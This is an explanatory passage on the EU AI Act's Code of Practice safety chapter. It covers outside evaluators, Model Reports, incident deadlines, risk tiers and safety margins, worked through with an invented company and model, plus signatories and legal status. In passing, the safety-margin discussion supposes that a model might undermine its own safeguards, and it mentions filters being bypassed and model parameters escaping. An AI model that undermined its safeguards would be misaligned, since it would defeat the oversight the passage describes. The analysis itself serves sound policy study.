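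An appendix lists measures for reaching the goal, including multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored parameters and background checks on staff with access to them. Norda can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

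### Outside evaluators

Norda's staff have a reason to want Heron released, so Appendix 3.5 requires Norda to have independent external evaluators test the model too, and to give them adequate access, information and time. The evaluators must not depend on Norda financially or be under its control. They also need expertise in the risk, sound information security and an agreement to protect any confidential information they receive.

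The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose Norda later builds a smaller model, Heron Mini. Norda can skip the outside evaluation for cyber risk if it foresees no materially different way for Mini to cause that harm, if Mini scores no higher than Heron on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and if Norda knows of nothing else that makes Mini materially riskier. Norda has to make this comparison separately for each risk.

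The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been assessed under the Code, provided that nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable. This exception should rarely help a company with a new flagship model, because such a model usually scores higher than its predecessors.

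The second exception applies if Norda searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find one. Norda may then release Heron without outside testing, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and it must explain in the Model Report why the exception applied.

A company should not have to shelve a model because every suitable laboratory is busy, so some exception of this kind is reasonable. But the Code does not say how much allowance to make for a missing evaluation. The exception may also apply most often to new kinds of risk, where there are few experts and an outside opinion would be most useful.

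After release, Norda must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless Heron counts as similarly safe. This duty applies even if Norda failed to find an evaluator before release. Norda must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

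### The Model Report

The Model Report is Norda's main account of Heron to the AI Office. Norda must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if Norda relies on a filter to block requests about dangerous viruses, it should say that its justification would be undermined if ways around the filter became widespread. The AI Office could later hold the company to that statement.

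The report also gives the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that an outsider can check whether the summary is fair. It describes the safeguards and their limitations, includes available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how Norda plans to develop the model over the next six months. Smaller companies can provide less detail.

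The AI Office must have access to the report by the time Heron goes on the market on 3 May. Norda can redact only what national security law requires. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version and the AI Office considers Norda to be acting in good faith. The interim version must justify the release and describe any material changes to the wider risks, but need not include the test results.

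These deadlines give the AI Office no set period to read the report before release, and the Code does not require the Office's approval. Under the extension, the Office might first see the full test results about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

Norda must update the report within a "reasonable" time if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a better test that reveals a missed capability. If the cause is a change that Norda plans to release, such as giving Heron access to new tools, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change.

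If Heron is among Norda's most capable models, Norda must also send an updated report at least every six months. This does not apply if Heron has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe for every identified risk. Each update must reach the AI Office within five business days of being confirmed.

### Who is responsible inside the company

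Commitment 8 requires Norda to assign four tasks: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. Under one arrangement that the Code accepts, a board committee oversees risk management, the head of research manages the risks that research creates, a chief risk officer monitors the work, and an internal auditor checks it. The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development.

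Norda must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include staff who feel able to raise concerns and managers who do not punish employees for reporting risks to the authorities. Such a culture is difficult to verify from documents, but anonymous staff surveys, which the Code also suggests, would provide some evidence.

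### After release

Norda must monitor how Heron behaves and how people use it. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. At a Taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to use such data to complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

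If Heron directly or indirectly contributes to a serious incident, Norda must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
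| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when Norda learns of Heron's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that Heron caused the harm is enough to require a report. Norda may take longer in exceptional circumstances. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

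A near miss, which could have become a serious incident but did not, has no such deadline. If a user obtains instructions for a dangerous virus but does nothing with them, Norda may have to update its Model Report, but it does not have to file an incident report within days.

Norda must keep its records of serious incidents for at least five years. It must keep detailed descriptions of Heron's architecture, tests and safeguards until at least May 2037, ten years after release, and give them to the AI Office on request.

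The public receives much less. Norda has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. Outside researchers can hardly challenge an assessment they have not seen, but a company could still argue that publishing a summary would not reduce any risk.

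### What kind of duty each commitment imposes

Most of the commitments require activities or documents. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) strengthens the reporting commitments instead of adding key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office set measures for checking compliance.

The Code still requires more than paperwork. Norda would break Commitment 3 if it tested Heron carelessly, even if it filed a complete report. But Norda could test Heron carefully, meet Commitment 3 and still have a dangerous model. Only Commitments 4, 5 and 6 make compliance depend on an outcome, and they measure that outcome largely against standards that Norda sets for itself.

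| Commitment | Main demand | Mixed? |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Safety mitigations | Outcome | Yes: the provider must adopt safeguards, and they must be robust enough to make the risks acceptable |
| 6. Security mitigations | Outcome | Yes: the provider must define a goal and adopt measures, and the measures must meet the goal |
| 2. Risk identification | Activity | No |
| 3. Risk analysis | Activity | No, though the work must meet a standard of quality |
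| 4. Acceptance determination | Activity | Yes: the provider makes a decision, but may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| 8. Internal responsibility | Activity | No |
| 1. Framework | Document | Yes: the provider must also carry out what the Framework describes |
| 7. Model Report | Document | No |
| 9. Serious-incident reporting | Document | Yes: the provider must also track incidents and investigate their causes |
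| 10. Records and public summaries | Document | No |

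## How does a provider decide that a risk is acceptable?

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a provider writes its own test of acceptable risk, applies it to its model, and may go ahead only if the model passes. The Code prescribes the form of the test in some detail but gives no figure for how much risk is too much. The provider's test also determines how good its safeguards under Commitments 5 and 6 must be.

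### Tiers and safety margins

Measure 4.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires a provider to "describe and justify" in its Framework how it will determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For the four specified risks, the provider must define "appropriate systemic risk tiers", each representing a level of risk. It must define each tier by what the model can do, such as answering a given share of questions about laboratory methods. It may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or direct estimates of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached.

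Because of that last condition, a company whose model exceeds its highest tier has to define a higher one. But the Code does not require the company to set a tier at which release becomes unacceptable. A tier can instead trigger stronger safeguards, which the Framework must outline.

The provider must also justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the "overall systemic risk", is acceptable. The overall risk matters because small risks add up. If a model had a 1% chance of causing each of four independent disasters, the chance of at least one would be almost 4%. The Code gives no method for combining risks, and a company that measures its risks by test scores cannot combine them, because virology and hacking scores have no common unit.

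When the provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. The provider should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
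- The safeguards may fail, because people get round them or switch them off, or because the model itself undermines them.

METR (2025) published a template Framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with example wording and placeholders. A company can copy its structure but still has to choose and defend its own limits.

| Matter | What the Code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
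| Measurement | For the four specified risks, measurable tiers based on capabilities | Which capabilities to test, and how |
| Limit | At least one tier above the model's current level | The level of each tier and the consequences of reaching it |
| Safety margin | It must be appropriate and take account of the three kinds of uncertainty | Its size and how to calculate it |
| Overall risk | It must be acceptable | How to combine the separate risks |
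| Decision | The provider may proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Who makes the decision, and by what process |

The word "appropriate" somewhat restricts the provider's freedom. The Code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A first tier set so high that no foreseeable model could reach it would fail that definition, because it would never affect a decision. The definition helps much less in choosing between two plausible limits.

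### A worked example

Take Norda, the invented company from the previous section, and its model Heron. All the figures in this example are invented too.

Norda tests Heron with 250 questions about handling viruses in a laboratory. The score is a proxy that should rise and fall with Heron's ability to help an amateur build a weapon, which Norda cannot safely observe. Heron scores 38%. Norda's Framework starts a tier at 50%, the score at which its virologists think a model would give an amateur serious help.

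Norda then adds its safety margin. Users of an earlier model found prompts and tools that raised the score 10 points above the best result of Norda's own testers, so Norda allows 10 points for capabilities its testers failed to elicit. It allows 6 points for measurement error, because a score of 38% on 250 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way. It allows 8 points for the gains it expects before the next full test in six months, as users connect Heron to better tools. Adding these to the 38% score gives 62%, so Norda treats the tier as reached.

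A less cautious manager could defend a smaller allowance for each item. She allows 5 points for the gap, which should have narrowed because Norda's testers have since adopted the users' techniques. She uses one standard error, about 3 points, instead of a 95% interval. She also promises to test Heron again after two months, so she allows for expected gains of about 3 points instead of 8.

| | Norda's margin | The manager's margin |
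|---|---|---|
| Heron's score | 38% | 38% |
| Capabilities not elicited | +10 | +5 |
| Measurement error | +6 | +3 |
| Expected gains before the next test | +8 | +3 |
| Adjusted score | 62% | 49% |
| Has Heron reached the 50% tier? | Yes | No |

The manager has a reason for each figure, and together the figures reverse the result. The result also depends on how Norda combines the three allowances. Norda adds them up, which assumes that it will need all three in full. If it treated them as independent errors, it could take the square root of the sum of their squares, a standard way to combine such errors. That would reduce the margin from 24 points to 14 and put Heron at 52%, barely inside the tier.

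Norda must describe its margin in the Model Report, so the AI Office would at least see which figures it used. Past results are probably the best check on those figures. If users had beaten Norda's testers by 10 points on each of its last three models, an allowance of 5 points would be hard to justify.

### Going ahead or holding back

Under Measure 4.2, a provider "will only proceed" with the development, release or use of a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Since the rule covers development, a signatory may have to pause training if the risk becomes unacceptable. Article 55 may not require that, because it is unclear whether its duty to mitigate applies before release.

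If the risks are unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take steps to make them acceptable before it proceeds. It must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The measure sets no deadline for restricting or withdrawing a model that is already on the market.

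Reaching a tier therefore doesn't have to stop a release. Suppose Norda's Framework accepts a model above the 50% tier as long as the help users can actually get stays below 50%. Norda installs a filter on its servers and hires specialists to get round it. They extract correct answers to 12% of the questions. Norda adds 20 points for bypasses and prompting techniques the specialists may have missed, and keeps its allowances of 6 and 8 points for measurement error and expected gains. The total is 46%, so Norda decides the risk is acceptable and releases Heron with the filter. With the manager's smaller margin, Heron would not have reached the tier, and Norda could have released it without the filter.

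Norda's decision now depends on the filter. The more Norda's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the Code requires Norda to test it, including against deliberate attacks. If someone later publishes a reliable way round the filter, users can get the full capability measured by Heron's original 38%, and by Norda's own margin the true figure could be as high as 62%. The risk would no longer be acceptable under Norda's criteria, and Norda would have to fix the filter, restrict access or withdraw the model.

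### Other ways to set a limit

Companies use capability tiers because they can test a model's capabilities before release. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need and how well society can defend itself. Heron's 50% tier does not directly show how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill.

A limit on probability and severity would address this directly. Suppose a rule allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that Heron would cause an attack killing 1,000 people. Norda would have to estimate how many people would attempt such an attack with Heron's help, and how much Heron would raise each person's chance of success. If 1,000 people tried each year and Heron raised each one's chance by one in a million, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If only 10 people tried, it would be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the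 limit. Norda cannot reliably tell which number of attempts is closer to the truth.

The Code lets providers use risk estimates of this kind alongside capabilities. This is sensible because, to make the estimate, a company has to state how much real-world risk it thinks a given capability score implies, and it can then test whether a model reaches that score.

Another approach compares the new risk with risks that people already face. Under one of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, for example, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. For an AI model, the comparison might be with what an amateur could already do using a search engine and older models. This avoids attributing to a model the risk from information that anyone can find. However, if each company may add a little to the risk that its competitors'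 models already pose, the baseline can keep rising even though no single release seems to add much.

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To keep such comparisons from drifting, it requires a safety margin wide enough to cover gaps in what the company knows about the reference model and errors in measurement. If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence casts doubt on its safety, the company has six months to find another reference model or apply the full set of commitments to the model that relied on it.

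A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "Heron will not enable an amateur to make a dangerous virus", and breaks it down into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the safety case, and the platform may not operate until the regulator accepts it.

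The Code does not require a safety case by name, but the "detailed justification" in the Model Report could take that form. A safety case can combine evidence that no single score captures, such as the strength of a filter and how quickly a company responds to misuse. But it is unreliable if the people preparing it assume its conclusion. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A company that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake. Even a good safety case requires someone to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

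### Why aviation and nuclear power have numbers

Regulators in some other industries state the acceptable level of risk as a number. Under European and American guidance for large aircraft, each system failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The figure is based on accident records. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators therefore set a target of one per ten million flight hours for all such failures together, assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the target equally among them.

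In nuclear power, the US regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. No reactor runs that long, so engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails and calculate which combinations would damage the core.

Both calculations depend on parts that engineers can study separately and on long records of how those parts behave. A language model does not have parts with known failure rates, and its developer may replace it within months. There is no record of catastrophes caused by such models from which to estimate a rate. Misuse is also harder to predict than mechanical failure, because people who want to cause harm look for the weakest safeguard and switch methods when one stops working.

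Even in aviation, a numerical limit leaves room for the manufacturer's judgement. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so the strictest limit did not apply to it. Such activations contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A numerical limit for AI models would be open to the same kind of error and would be based on much weaker data.

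### How the wording changed

The drafters tried several ways of handling the limit. The first draft, of November 2024, tied safeguards to tiers of severity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft on General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law firm RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models* reports that the draft also required providers to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level".

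The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, went furthest towards a common standard. It required providers to define a tier of unacceptable risk for every systemic risk they identified, including large-scale illegal discrimination, and to place their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. Providers also had to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". The draft encouraged them to also consider a model's benefits when justifying a release.

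Under the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, providers would compare their results with "pre-defined" acceptance criteria and use the comparison "to inform" the decision to proceed, with details set out in separate measures. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, welcomed the new measure on acceptance criteria because it made release decisions more transparent. The draft also committed providers to reduce risks to acceptable levels and then "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate".

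Under the final Code, a provider may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, whereas previously the comparison only informed its choice. But the standard for acceptability is looser. The final text omits the comparable scale, the compulsory tier of unacceptable risk and the specific reference to guidance on that tier. It also omits the commitment to keep reducing risks that are already acceptable, so a provider that has met its own limit need not reduce risks further. Commitment 4 does not mention benefits, though a company can still include them in its criteria.

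### Who should set the criterion?

The best reason for letting providers set the criterion is that they know the most about their models. Norda's staff have watched Heron develop for months and know which safeguards failed in early tests. The AI Office may not see a full account of the model until Heron goes on sale, or later.

Companies can also revise their criteria faster than a regulator can. A test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be too easy next year. If the rules set a fixed number on a named test, companies would have an incentive to train their models to score just below it. The chairs who led the third draft had this kind of problem in mind when they advised against unnecessary proxy metrics and asked for measures that are hard to circumvent.

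The AI Office also has no agreed metric to impose. The final Code acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and its drafters wanted companies to compete in developing better ones. If the Office had chosen a single test in 2025, it could have held back that work and given a false impression of precision.

A provider has a conflict of interest when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It earns money from a release, while most of the people who would suffer in an attack have no say in the decision. The pressure to release grows when a competitor is about to launch. The Code encourages incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and its internal checks and outside evaluators also help, but the provider still decides which score is too high.

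Uneven standards are a second problem. Norda might set its tier at 50% while a competitor sets one at 70% on the same test, and each might have a reasonable justification. The public would then face more risk from the competitor's model, and Norda would lose business by being more careful. Companies' published criteria already differ enough to make comparisons difficult.

A provider can also change its own limits, although it must keep a log explaining how and why each version of its Framework has changed. Suppose Heron's successor scores 55% before any safety margin and Norda responds by raising the tier to 65%. Norda might have a good reason, such as new evidence that people need more practical skill than the test assumes, or it might just want to release the model. The Code does not expressly prohibit changing a tier after seeing the results. The third draft's term "pre-defined" would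 have made such a change harder to defend. Under the final text, the AI Office receives the new Framework and can question whether the tier is still appropriate, but Norda does not need its approval.

The arguments from knowledge and speed justify letting companies design their own tests, but they are much weaker reasons for letting companies decide how much harm the public should accept. Virologists at Norda may know better than any official what a score of 50% means for an amateur's chance of making a virus, but they can't determine from that expertise whether society should tolerate that chance. In aviation, the authority sets the tolerable failure rate and the manufacturer shows how its aircraft meets it.

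The AI Office could move in that direction without rewriting the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with its guidance on the Act. It could start by setting a figure for severity, as California's SB 53 does, because severity is easier to define than probability. It could then ask every provider to estimate how likely its model is to contribute to harm above that figure, and to explain how its tiers keep that likelihood low. The estimates would be rough, but the Office could compare them, and a company with a much more lenient limit than the others would have to explain why. In their statement on the final Code, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters asked the Office to issue guidance continually and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, but they did not propose a common level of acceptable risk.

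## Does following the Code of Practice satisfy the law?

A provider that sets its own limit on risk in the way the Code allows has kept Commitment 4. That is good evidence that it has also met Article 55, but the Commission can still find that a provider broke the law while following the Code.

### Codes and harmonised standards

The Act gives more weight to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a model that conforms to it is presumed to meet the Act's duties, but only those that the standard covers. Conforming to a standard on model testing, for example, would not help a provider show that its cybersecurity was adequate.

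Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The article's next sentence gives a presumption of conformity to standards and does not mention codes. The European Parliament and Council have since confirmed in Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", contrary to what some commentators have written.

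Suppose Norda, the invented company from the earlier sections, tests its model Heron exactly as a published standard prescribes, and the Commission thinks the tests are too weak. The Commission would have to presume that Norda had complied, and then rebut that presumption. If Norda had followed only the Code, the Commission would weigh that fact alongside the rest of the evidence. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because an EU authority normally has to prove any infringement it alleges.

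No harmonised standard for Article 55 is close to publication. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to finish their delayed AI standards by the end of 2026. The Commission requested these standards in M/593 and its amendment, M/613. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation circulated to national delegations, describes them as a way to meet the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

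Months after the Code's publication, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. The new standards that the Omnibus tells it to request also concern high-risk systems. The Commission made its original request for high-risk standards in 2023, so a standard for Article 55 could take years even if it requested one now. Until then, the Code is the main tool providers have for showing compliance.

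### Can a signatory keep every commitment and still breach Article 55?

Following the Code can satisfy the law but does not guarantee compliance, because a voluntary code cannot change a duty in an EU regulation. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of one representative per member state, have found the Code adequate, but their assessment does not bind the Court of Justice.

Such a case would be unusual, because many of the Code's commitments are as open-ended as Article 55. For example, the Code requires "appropriate" risk tiers and a state-of-the-art Framework. If Norda ignored a cheap safeguard that every competent developer knew about, it would probably break the Code as well as the Act.

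A conflict is more likely where the Code is specific. Commitment 6, for example, requires Norda to plan for a hostile state only if it expects one to attack. Suppose Norda expects no such attack, meets its Security Goal, and then loses Heron's parameters to a foreign intelligence service. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and a court could decide that, for a model as dangerous as Heron, this includes some defence against states. Norda would then have breached the Act despite following the Code.

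The Commission would struggle to fine Norda, however. Norda could answer a charge of negligence by pointing out that it had followed a code the Commission endorsed. EU law also protects a company's legitimate expectations when an authority has given it precise assurances. A general finding that the Code is adequate is probably not a precise assurance that every signatory complies with the law, but it would make Norda's conduct look careful. The Commission would have a stronger case for requiring Norda to improve its security than for punishing it for past conduct.

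### Does breaking a commitment breach Article 55?

Following the Code of Practice does not automatically satisfy the law. Signing the Code does not turn it into law, and the Commission can impose fines for infringements of the Act. Whether breaking a commitment in the Code also breaches the Act depends on how closely that commitment corresponds to a duty in Article 55.

If Norda gives the AI Office its Framework eight business days after confirming it, instead of five, Norda has broken a commitment under the Code. Article 55 does not mention Frameworks, and a three-day delay does not make Heron more dangerous, so Norda has almost certainly not breached the Act. A late incident report is more serious. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code allows ten days for an initial report of a death. If Norda took two months to report a death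 without a good reason, the Commission could use the Code's deadline as evidence that the delay was undue.

The case is harder if Norda skips the independent external evaluation without qualifying for an exception. The Act does not expressly require outside evaluators, but Norda could no longer rely on the Code to show that its testing was good enough. It would need other evidence, perhaps from having a separate internal team repeat the tests. Article 55(2) does not specify what happens when a signatory follows only part of the Code. The most sensible reading is that the signatory loses the Code's support for the part it did not follow. The European Commission likewise says that a provider that opts out of a whole chapter loses the Code's benefits "in that respect".

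### Who has signed, and what they gain

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies, including Amazon and Mistral AI, as having signed the whole Code. It also listed xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. At least one company on an earlier Commission list, Accexible, no longer appears. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the list does not include reasons for removals.

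The safety chapter affects fewer than 21 companies, because it is relevant only to the few with models in the stricter class. A provider that neither has nor plans such a model can still sign the chapter, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover.

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its choice was legally unusual. Article 56(7) allows a provider without systemic-risk models to limit itself to the parts of a code that concern Article 53, but it does not mention signing only the part on Article 55. The Commission accepted the signature anyway. For Article 55, xAI is therefore in the same position as the full signatories, while for transparency and copyright it must demonstrate compliance by other means. A court challenge is unlikely, since the arrangement suits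 both xAI and the Commission.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are also absent from the list of signatories.

The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep their commitments under the Code, and says they will benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. Non-signatories may receive more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Commission has not promised to limit the number of requests it sends to signatories.

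Signing can also reduce a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount, and under its guidelines, carrying out those commitments may count as a mitigating factor. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

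That accusation goes too far, since Meta has been able to refuse. But signing is attractive to a company that already does most of what the Code requires, because it takes little extra work and gives the company a clearer idea of what the regulator will check. These advantages matter less to a company that would have to change its practices substantially, because the Commission keeps all its powers over signatories.

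### What a non-signatory must show

A provider that does not follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not define "adequate". The Commission expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil its duties, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. Providers can submit these reports through EU SEND, the Commission's electronic filing system.

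The gap analysis makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, but it does not oblige them to match every measure. Article 41 requires providers that depart from common specifications, a different instrument, to reach a level "at least equivalent". Article 55(2) has no such wording for codes, so a provider's alternative has to meet Article 55, which may require less than the Code does.

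If Norda had not signed the Code, it might give the AI Office continuous access to its test results instead of updating its Model Report every six months. In its gap analysis, it could argue that the Office would then learn of new dangers sooner. It could also leave out a measure that goes further than the Act, as the Code's rule on pausing training may do. Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act is strongest for measures like this.

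Norda would have to do everything Article 55 directly requires, such as adversarial testing. It might start from its framework under California's SB 53, but it would have to add an assessment of systemic risks that SB 53 does not define as catastrophic, including risks to fundamental rights.

Under Article 55(2), a non-signatory "shall demonstrate" its compliance, so the provider must act first. If it sends the AI Office nothing, or only a general assurance that its model is safe, the Commission can argue that it has breached Article 55(2) without first proving that the model is dangerous. But Article 55(2) does not require the provider to wait for the Commission's assessment before releasing the model, and the Commission has no deadline for completing that assessment.

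### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, which is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. The Act did not explain what general validity meant. On a strong reading, every provider would have had to demonstrate compliance through the approved code, whether or not it had signed. On a weaker reading, approval would only have confirmed across the Union that providers could rely on the code.

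The Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, as shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish its assessment. The legislature explained in Recital 41 that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have so little legal effect.

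Since the amendment, the Commission can no longer approve a code, but Article 55(2) still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code. Read literally, this could mean that no provider can adhere to an approved code, so even signatories must demonstrate alternative means of compliance, which would defeat the purpose of the Code. Recital 41 supports a better reading, under which providers can rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, evidently a slip for Article 55(2), because Article 54(2) concerns the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU.

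The deletion also makes it harder to turn the Code's voluntary criteria into binding ones. The Commission still has other instruments, but each has conditions:

| Instrument | When it is available | What a provider that does not follow it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Now | Other adequate means of compliance |
| Harmonised standard | After a Commission request, drafting by a standards body and publication of a reference in the Official Journal | Other adequate means of compliance |
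| Common specifications, Article 41 | If a requested standard is refused, late or unsatisfactory, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable period | A solution at least equivalent to the specifications |
| Common rules, Article 56(9) | If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or the Code is found inadequate | Probably no alternative, because the rules would be binding |

Providers cannot use common specifications to show compliance until the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models. Article 40(2) requires it to request standards covering Chapter V "as applicable". Osborne Clarke questions in a footnote whether the Omnibus replaced that text, but the adopted regulation only adds a subparagraph to Article 40(2), so the requirement appears to remain.

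Common rules would be the most direct way to bind every provider. But the Code was finished before the August 2025 deadline and the Commission has found it adequate, so the Commission would first have to reverse its own assessment. It could point to new evidence, since the amended Article 56(6) requires it to regularly monitor whether codes achieve their objectives. A provider might reply that Article 56(9) was meant only for the first assessment. Even if the Commission won that argument, it would have to declare the Code inadequate after most of the leading developers had signed it and spent money following it. A committee of member-state representatives could also block the rules.

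Suppose the AI Office wants all providers to use the same figure for severe harm when they set their risk tiers. It could put the figure in guidance, which the signatories have agreed to follow but Meta has not. It could also propose an updated Code, since it plans to review the text at least every two years, but signatories that disliked the figure could decline to sign the new version. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could have tried to extend the new version to all providers.

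Losing the power to give the Code general validity matters little for the current version. General validity would have required Meta to write its own criteria for acceptable risk, as signatories already do, but it would not have given the Commission a common risk limit to enforce. The loss would matter more if a later version of the Code set such a limit.

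## Do risk-management and documentation duties change what companies do?

Most of the Code's commitments require planning, testing and reporting rather than a given level of safety. Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation, and governments have used it for food processors, mines, railways and chemical plants. The evidence from these industries is moderately encouraging. Planning duties seem to change what companies do, especially when the changes cost little or inspectors can measure the result. But for the most capable AI models, the changes can be very expensive and nobody can measure the result directly.

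### Why governments regulate planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and output. A rule that every meat plant must install a certain type of refrigerator regulates how the plant acts. A limit on bacteria in the finished meat regulates its output. A management-based rule regulates planning. The plant must identify its hazards, choose measures against them and keep records, but the rule does not prescribe the measures or the result.

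This approach is most useful when the government cannot easily measure output, and when companies differ too much or change too quickly for one technical rule to suit them all. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI fits this description. Developers build models in many ways, change them often and sell them for a wide range of uses. A fixed rule can easily fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator banned developers from using data on race, for example, a model could still learn to discriminate by race from postcodes.

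Coglianese and Crum compare management duties to a dog's leash, which leaves the dog room to explore but protects other people only if someone holds the other end. An accident they describe shows how human oversight can fail. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car hit and killed a woman 5.6 seconds after detecting her crossing the street. The human supervisor, who was supposed to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

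### When a company will carry out its plan

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out what such a rule must require. A company first decides whether to make a plan, which costs C. It then learns what the plan would involve and decides whether to carry it out. M is the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, and E(M) is the gain it expects before planning. Without penalties, the company plans only if E(M) exceeds C, and carries out the plan only if M is greater than zero.

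| Is planning worth its cost to the company? | Is carrying out the plan worth it? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
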